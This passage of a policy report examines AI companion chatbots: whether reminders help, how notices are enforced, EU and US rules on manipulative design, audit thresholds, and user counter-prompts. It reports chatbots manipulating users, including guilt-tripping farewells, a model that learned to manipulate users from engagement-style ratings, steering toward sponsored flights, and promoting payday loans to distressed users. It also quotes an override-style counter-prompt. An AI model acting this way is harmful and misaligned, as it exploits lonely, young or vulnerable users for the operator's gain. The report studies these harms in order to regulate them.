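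### Whether reminders help or harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher, worry about companion chatbots as much as the lawmakers do, but they object to the reminder rules. They set out their objections in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes the article as an opinion paper. The article bases its argument on earlier research on attachment and self-disclosure rather than a trial of reminders.

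Several studies have found that people who feel connected to chatbots already know they are not human, and that knowing this does not prevent strong attachments, according to Campos-Castillo in an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*. In a podcast by Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Michal Luria, a co-author of the chatbot taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues, similarly says that very few users in their ongoing research are unaware that they are talking to an AI.

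Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge them, so a reminder that no human is listening might encourage them to reveal more. Decades of research show that sharing intimate details can deepen attachment. According to WUWM (2026), Laestadius also says that the law does not protect what people tell a chatbot the way it protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer.

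Reminders might distress other users. Some people get support from a companion but are sad that it is artificial, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Campos-Castillo fears that reminding an isolated person of this could increase the risk of suicidal thoughts if they long to join the companion in its own reality. The evidence for this is thin and includes press coverage of two teenagers who died, both of whom had written a phrase associated with "shifting" to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether their interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether other problems caused both.

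Supporters of reminders accept that users may already know they are talking to an AI. Assemblyman Alex Bores says that people know a companion is an AI, but that "you start to treat it like it is a human". He argues that a reminder interrupts this growing emotional attachment, according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul's office likewise listed the reminder requirement under the words "Interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

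The critics' claims are hard to reconcile. If a reminder is useless because people already know the information in it, it should not make them confide more or feel worse. It can do harm only if thinking about a familiar fact changes how people feel, and then it might also do some of the good that Bores expects. The effect could depend on the user, since a reminder might lead someone with friends to put the phone down but make someone without friends feel lonelier and keep typing.

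Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave periodic reminders to some companion users but not others and followed both groups. The closest test is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, in which a banner stated throughout a short chat that the user was talking to an AI. This identity disclosure raised warmth towards the chatbot by an estimated 1.35 points out of 100 (90% confidence interval −0.96 to 3.65), so it had little effect in either direction. People who also saw the intent disclosure rated the chatbot about 5 points colder than those who saw only the identity disclosure.

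These people were discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot, so we can infer little from their ratings about how a lonely person would react to a reminder from a companion chatbot. A constant banner also doesn't interrupt the conversation as a reminder would. For people who already know their companion is an AI, there is better support for the claim that reminders do little than for the claim that they do harm, but neither has been tested directly.

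A trial should separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the message. One group could see "You are talking to an AI", another could see "You have been chatting for three hours", and a third could see nothing. If the time message worked just as well, lawmakers could drop the AI reminder, which might hurt people. The time message might also suit users with ADHD who lose track of time. Among the notices in the table, only SB 243's reminder to take a break resembles it, and operators do not have to show that reminder to adults. Researchers would need far more participants to measure an effect on suicidal thoughts than to measure whether chats get shorter.

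Differences between state laws could provide some evidence sooner. New York has required reminders for adults since November 2025, and California has not. Researchers with access to an app's records could compare how long adults in each state chatted before and after that date. This would not work if the company had introduced the reminders everywhere, which may be simpler than running two versions.

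### What notices give regulators and courts

A notice can be worth requiring even if users ignore it, because it is easier to check for a missing notice than to establish that a reply was manipulative. An investigator can check with a few screenshots whether a companion chatbot shows its notice on time. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation without having to prove that anyone was harmed. A company that left out the notice for 30 days could face a penalty of up to $450,000.

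This makes it easy to punish an operator for a missing notice, but not for a guilt-inducing reply. The operator in the example showed its notice on time, so the attorney general would have no case under the notification rule. The annual reports that California's SB 243 requires from July 2027 have a similar gap. Operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts, but not how their companion chatbots respond when users say goodbye.

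Under SB 243, users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A minor who never got the three-hour reminder would need to show that its absence caused harm, and the company could reply that there is no good evidence that such reminders work. Weak evidence that a notice works can therefore make the duty to give it harder to enforce through private lawsuits.

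Adam's Law will raise the possible cost of a violation by letting public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child if the violation is negligent and $15,000 if it is intentional. If an operator negligently failed to show the AI notice to 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. This gives companies a strong reason to show the notice, whether or not it helps the children who read it.

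Intent disclosures could give regulators another basis for enforcement. If a company stated that it did not train its companion to prolong conversations and an auditor found that it did, a regulator could pursue the false statement without first defining manipulation. Such disclosures may also make people think less of a company, as the harsher judgements of the campaign in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggest.

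A company might also cite a notice to defend itself, arguing that the user knew the companion was only software. California limits that defence because the duties in both of its companion laws add to a company's other legal duties, so showing the reminder would not excuse a company from consumer protection law, for example. A court could still consider the notice when deciding whether the company had misled the user about what the companion was.

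## Choosing protections that do not depend on users noticing

The companion that threatened to cry at 10:30 complied with New York's notification rule, but its user stayed. A ban on such replies, or a duty to answer "goodnight" with a plain farewell, could have protected the user even if they noticed nothing. Someone else, such as an auditor, a regulator or the company itself, would have to notice the violations.

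| Protection | What it requires | Best evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | An authority proves that a company broke the law | Dark patterns change behaviour in many experiments | Harm is hard to prove, or the law does not cover chatbots |
| Neutral defaults | Features that mainly serve the company start switched off | Almost nobody unticks a ticked box | The company nags users to switch them on |
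| Clean exit | A goodbye gets a plain farewell | A randomised test of farewell messages | Most chats end without a goodbye |
| Friction before payment | A separate step comes before any charge | It weakened two of three dark patterns in one experiment | It does not protect time or attention |
| Audits | Testers check the model before and after release | One audit found large differences between companion apps | They miss manipulation aimed at a few users |
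| No engagement targets | The company does not train for time spent or messages sent | Training on simulated ratings produced manipulation | Other targets can have the same effect |
| Counter-prompts | The user asks for a neutral comparison | They nearly eliminated sponsored flight recommendations | The user has to know about them and remember |

### European bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under recital 29, which explains the ban, a technique can count even if people are aware of it, as long as they cannot control or resist it. The ban can therefore cover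 designs for which a notice is of little use.

To apply Article 5 to a chatbot reply such as "I'll just wait here alone and try not to cry", an authority would have to prove every element of the ban. Harm may be harder to prove than intent, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback. Spending 15 minutes comforting a chatbot would not be significant harm on its own, but doing so every night adds up to 91 hours a year, and recital 29 allows authorities to count harm that accumulates. They would still need evidence of a serious effect, such as lost sleep, and evidence that the replies caused it.

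A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act uses the European Accessibility Act's definition of disability, which includes long-term mental impairments that may, together with barriers, hinder full participation in society. ADHD can meet this definition, though perhaps not for everyone with a diagnosis.

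Even if the definition is met, the authority would have to show that the system exploited a vulnerability due to ADHD, that this distorted the person's behaviour, and that significant harm followed or was likely. The mixed results from the mock social network would do little to prove this. The general ban may be easier to use on behalf of someone with ADHD, because it requires no evidence about ADHD.

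Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, even if it causes no significant harm. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmark misled people about which accounts X had verified.

But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that description, although a companion app's public gallery of user-made characters might. Article 25 also does not cover practices that fall under EU consumer or data protection law, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

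The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission announced on 11 November in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), would close much of this gap. Article 10 of the proposal uses similar wording to Article 25 but would bind every trader with an online interface. An accompanying blacklist would make ten deceptive designs, such as fake notifications, illegal in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend the list without a new law. Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

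The proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as a clarification of existing law. The clarification matters for AI companions because a guilt-inducing farewell usually leads the user to spend more time rather than money. A court might still have to decide whether "operating" an interface includes the sentences a model writes.

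The proposed rules are not in force. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers chatbots that businesses offer to consumers. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that this directive often prohibits deceptive design, but that companies kept using such designs because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. Regulators would not need those assessments for designs on a blacklist.

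### American cases about charges

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices without a specific law on dark patterns. Its largest dark-pattern cases have concerned money. In December 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing button layouts in Fortnite that led players to buy items by accident, sometimes with a single press. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime, so Amazon can no longer label that option "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

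These cases show that a regulator can get a design changed for every customer, including those who never noticed it, but they also took years. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, and customers had complained about Prime long before that.

A companion's guilt trip would be harder to challenge. A practice is unfair under American law if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The injury is harder to document when a user loses an evening rather than money, because no bank statement records it. The company could also argue that an adult can avoid the injury by closing the app, and a prominent notice would strengthen that argument. The FTC could instead call the message deceptive if it says the companion is crying, but it would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable users, most of whom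 know that they are talking to software.

### Defaults, exits and payment steps

Design duties specify what a company must build, so an authority does not have to prove that a particular user was harmed. They range from default settings to what happens before a payment.

In Mildner and colleagues' mock social network, almost all participants, with and without ADHD, left a pre-ticked box ticked. They were handling a fictional character's data, and people may be more careful with their own, but they would have to be much more careful for defaults to stop mattering.

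There is reason to doubt Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act, because its protection partly depends on users noticing. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, and mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. A draft that journalists saw two days before publication covered AI systems that prolong conversations by simulating a personal relationship, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). A user would have to recognise that such a feature was keeping them online and then find the switch.

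The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. Consultation respondents are not a random sample, and the figure covers only those who wanted action, so it does not show what most users want.

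Companies can also make an off switch annoying to use, or use it as an excuse for keeping a manipulative feature. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law, and wants the final text to make clear that offering a switch does not make a manipulative feature lawful.

For companion apps, the most useful design duty may be to let users leave easily. When a user types goodbye, the app could send a short farewell and stop. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing more. Few of the protections in the table have such direct evidence from a chatbot.

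A rule requiring a clean exit when users say goodbye would miss most conversations, because most contain no farewell. A company could also try to keep users in the chat before they say goodbye, for example by promising a surprise whenever replies slow down. In addition, "goodbye" can come from someone who is thinking of suicide, so an app that always answered with one line and closed the chat would be dangerous. The rule therefore needs an exception for signs of crisis, which the app would have to detect.

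Joshi and colleagues recommend similar changes in their report on chatbots, including natural breaks in conversations, choices that users can reverse and summaries of how much time people spend. Role play and simulated emotion would be available to anyone who chose them. The researchers based these proposals on a taxonomy and did not test them in the report.

The BeanStocks study by Zac and colleagues, in *Behavioural Public Policy*, gives some experimental support for friction before payment. Confirmshaming and the roach motel both had weaker effects at the payment page, though the faded reject button kept working. The roach motel's increase in acceptance over the neutral offer was no longer statistically significant there.

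Everyone had to see the payment page before buying, so the experiment did not randomly vary friction. Acceptance would probably fall at any second step, as people lose interest or remember what they are spending, so the more informative result is that the gap between the manipulated groups and the neutral group shrank for two of the designs. Bogliacino and colleagues' confirmation page, by contrast, made almost no difference. On that page people repeated a decision, while on the BeanStocks page they faced a payment, so the kind of friction may matter more than the extra click.

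Zac and colleagues conclude that people are most exposed when a company already holds their card details and can charge them with one click. A companion app with a stored card fits this description. If users confirmed purchases inside the chat, the model could keep sending persuasive messages, such as "I've been waiting for you to see this one." A safer rule would require the price and the confirm button to appear on a separate screen where the model cannot add text.

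### Setting a threshold for an audit

Bans and design duties still need someone to check what models do. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use to assess risks before release, monitor them afterwards, and avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. The exemption could matter because a company with few employees can run a popular companion app.

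A regulator could set a numerical limit on a specific behaviour, which it cannot do for a standard as broad as "likely to create dependencies". Suppose it decided that no more than 5% of replies to a goodbye may pressure the user to stay. An auditor sends 200 farewells and fails the app if 16 or more replies apply such pressure. An app at the limit would produce 10 on average and fail fewer than one audit in 20. An app at 14%, the rate that De Freitas and colleagues found for Chai, would fail almost every time. An app at 8% would pass about half the time, so a regulator that wanted to distinguish 8% from 5% reliably would need a larger sample.

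This calculation assumes that the automated judge makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless farewells, an app with no manipulative farewells would appear to be exactly at the limit. The auditor should test the judge on replies that people have already classified, publish its error rates and have people review every reply that could decide the result.

The 5% figure would be a political choice. A company could also learn to pass the test by behaving well only after standard farewells, so auditors would need new phrases and samples of real conversations, especially to find manipulation aimed at a small group of users. Access to real conversations creates a privacy problem, because people tell AI companions things they tell nobody else.

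A regulator could also limit the effects of a reply rather than its wording. When users say goodbye, the company would randomly give some a plain farewell and others its usual reply, measure how much longer the second group stayed, and ask both groups the next day whether they were glad they had stayed as long as they did. This test would detect tactics that judges had no name for. It would miss users who are so attached to the companion that they never regret the time they spend with it.

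A ban on training assistants to maximize engagement would address the cause of manipulation. An inspector would check whether the company's training records show rewards for time spent, messages sent or return visits. The inspector would not need to read individual replies, and the rule would cover tactics that appear only in some conversations. The main evidence for the rule is the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate those users. Nobody has shown how much dropping these targets would reduce manipulation in a real companion app.

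The ban would also be easy to evade. A company could train ten versions of a model without any engagement reward and then release the one that users spend the most time with. That selects for engagement as a reward would, so the ban would have to cover release decisions too. Thumbs-up ratings are a harder case because they can reward flattery but can also indicate that an answer was correct. Roeingh notes that Article 14 of the KIDS Act, which contains the rule on emotional dependency, does not expressly address model training.

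### Manipulation, warmth and good advice

Roeingh gives the example of an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there and invites them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. A kind aunt might say all of this, but over several months the same messages from a companion could lead a child to rely on it and withdraw from other people.

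Whether a message is manipulative often depends on its context as well as its wording. "Please don't go yet" is a retention tactic when the user has work in the morning, but it may be the right thing to write to someone who has just mentioned suicide. Pressure can also benefit the user, as when a chatbot urges someone three times to have chest pain checked.

An auditor can learn more by checking whether a reply contains a false claim, such as that the chatbot will cry, than by judging whether it sounds warm. The auditor can also check who gains if the user complies and whether the chatbot stops when asked. An adviser with no stake in the outcome might well send the message about chest pain, but would have no reason to promise "one more thing" at bedtime. These checks settle the clear cases, but a companion that comforts a lonely teenager every evening will remain hard to judge, because the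 teenager may come to depend on the comfort that helps.

Memory can also both harm and help users. The KIDS Act would stop chatbots from carrying over information from a minor's earlier conversations except where safety requires it. A chatbot without memory is less likely to seem like a friend who knows the child. But without the exception, it might respond without taking into account that the child had mentioned suicide the night before. Even with the exception, a 15-year-old with ADHD who uses a chatbot to split homework into steps could have to explain their difficulties again every afternoon.

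### Asking the chatbot for a table

Users can also defend themselves by changing what they ask. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a chatbot worked for a travel site with sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the chatbot was given two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. Maier and colleagues then added one of four instructions to the user's message, each no longer than about thirty tokens (words or parts of words).

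The table shows how often the chatbot recommended the sponsored flight. Ten of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

| Instruction added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
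| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The user's instruction to make a table also worked better than a company system prompt telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest. The system prompt reduced the rate from 45% to 26%, while the table instruction brought it to zero. The comparison favours the table instruction because that instruction also told the model to choose by price. Maier and colleagues did not test the same wording in the system prompt, where it might have protected every customer.

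Choosing by price also works only when price is what matters. Someone looking for a good novel or a therapist can't expect good advice from asking for the cheapest acceptable one. At least the OpenAI models are also old, so current assistants may respond differently to both the sponsorship and the table.

The greater weakness is that someone has to suspect a problem before typing the instruction. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, 22.3% of people noticed bias in a persuasive chatbot without a disclosure. If the same share of travellers added the request for a table, the sponsored rate across the open-weight models would fall from 46.9% to

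0.223 × 1.0% + 0.777 × 46.9% ≈ 36.7%

A remedy that works almost perfectly for those who use it would then remove only about a fifth of the problem. Maier and colleagues call AI literacy the strongest lever they measured, but they measured prompts and did not teach anyone to use them. People would also have to remember the instruction every time, which could be especially hard for some users with ADHD. Saving it as a standing instruction would help, and if a shop showed a neutral table by default, users would not have to remember anything.

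Maier and colleagues did not test the counter-prompts in their most worrying case. In it, a user described financial distress to a chatbot instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. Such a lender or loan appeared in the two OpenAI models' replies in all 200 trials, and in the open-weight models' replies in 958 of 1,000. Someone who needs money tonight is unlikely to ask for a comparison table first, and a ban on promoting such loans to people in distress would not depend on their asking.

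### The case for stopping at disclosure

Disclosure has an advantage over these alternatives because it leaves adults free to choose. Someone may know exactly why an AI companion sounds jealous and still enjoy it. A rule that removed the jealousy would replace that person's judgement with the regulator's, and critics would fairly call that paternalism.

The objection is stronger against some protections than others. Banning fake countdown timers removes nothing a customer would knowingly ask for, and requiring an easy exit restricts only the company. But a compulsory limit on session length stops people from doing what they want. Making emotional role play opt-in falls in between, because everyone can still have it, but some people who would have liked it will never find the setting.

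Users could also lose features they value. Personalised recommendations and chatbots that remember their users can be useful, and some long-term users of AI companions report less loneliness. Regulators should weigh these losses against the harm they hope to prevent. In the impact assessment that Domínguez de Olazábal cites, the Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each EU resident. But the Commission was estimating the benefits of its own proposal, and the value of lost time depends heavily on which hours are counted as lost.

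The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) criticises the term "addictive design" as vague. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission confuses addiction with attention. Grady also warns that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television, which would invite arbitrary enforcement.

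The warning about definitions is serious. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that "addictive design" is new to the operative text of EU legislative proposals. Companies therefore have little to guide them. But a law can address an unwanted charge, or a chatbot that tries to keep users talking after they say goodbye, without diagnosing anyone. Such a chatbot also differs from a novel because it can produce new text in response to a user's attempt to leave. Grady's objection is therefore strongest against broad bans on excessive use, and weakest against a blacklist of specific tactics or a numerical limit for farewells.

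A rule aimed at people with ADHD would require companies to identify them by asking, demanding proof or inferring the condition from behaviour. Many people hide their ADHD, some with help from chatbots, and a rule could force them to choose between disclosing it and going without protection. It might also suggest that adults with ADHD cannot manage their own affairs. A company could use the same information to target these users.

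The Digital Fairness Act partly accounts for this danger. Its limits on personalised prices for vulnerable consumers would not require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. This weakens the protection, because the ban applies only when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is vulnerable.

### Protecting everyone or protecting a group

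A rule that covers all users doesn't require identifying who is vulnerable, and it usually reaches more of the people at risk. Suppose, with invented rates, that a manipulative farewell harms 20% of users with ADHD and 10% of others. Among a million adult users, 28,000 would have ADHD if the 2.8% estimate is right. The farewell would harm 5,600 of them and 97,200 of the others. A rule that protected only users with ADHD, even if it worked perfectly, would miss about 95% of the people harmed, although each user with ADHD faced twice the risk.

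Zac and colleagues also support broad restrictions, based on the BeanStocks results. They leave room for extra protection on grounds such as age or infirmity, but they did not measure ADHD.

Vulnerability also changes with circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal lists exhaustion, loneliness, distress and money worries, which can affect anyone. The Digital Fairness Act partly reflects this by extending vulnerability beyond disability, age and credulity to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition of personal circumstances. The wording still sets a high bar, which ordinary tiredness may not meet.

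General rules can fail a minority if designers test them only on the majority. A full-screen break message might suit most people but ruin an hour's work for a developer with ADHD. Regulators could require companies to include people with ADHD in tests of defaults, exits and payment steps, and to report those participants' results separately when there are enough of them. Companies could also offer every user settings for time alerts, plainer replies and a spending limit, without asking for a diagnosis.
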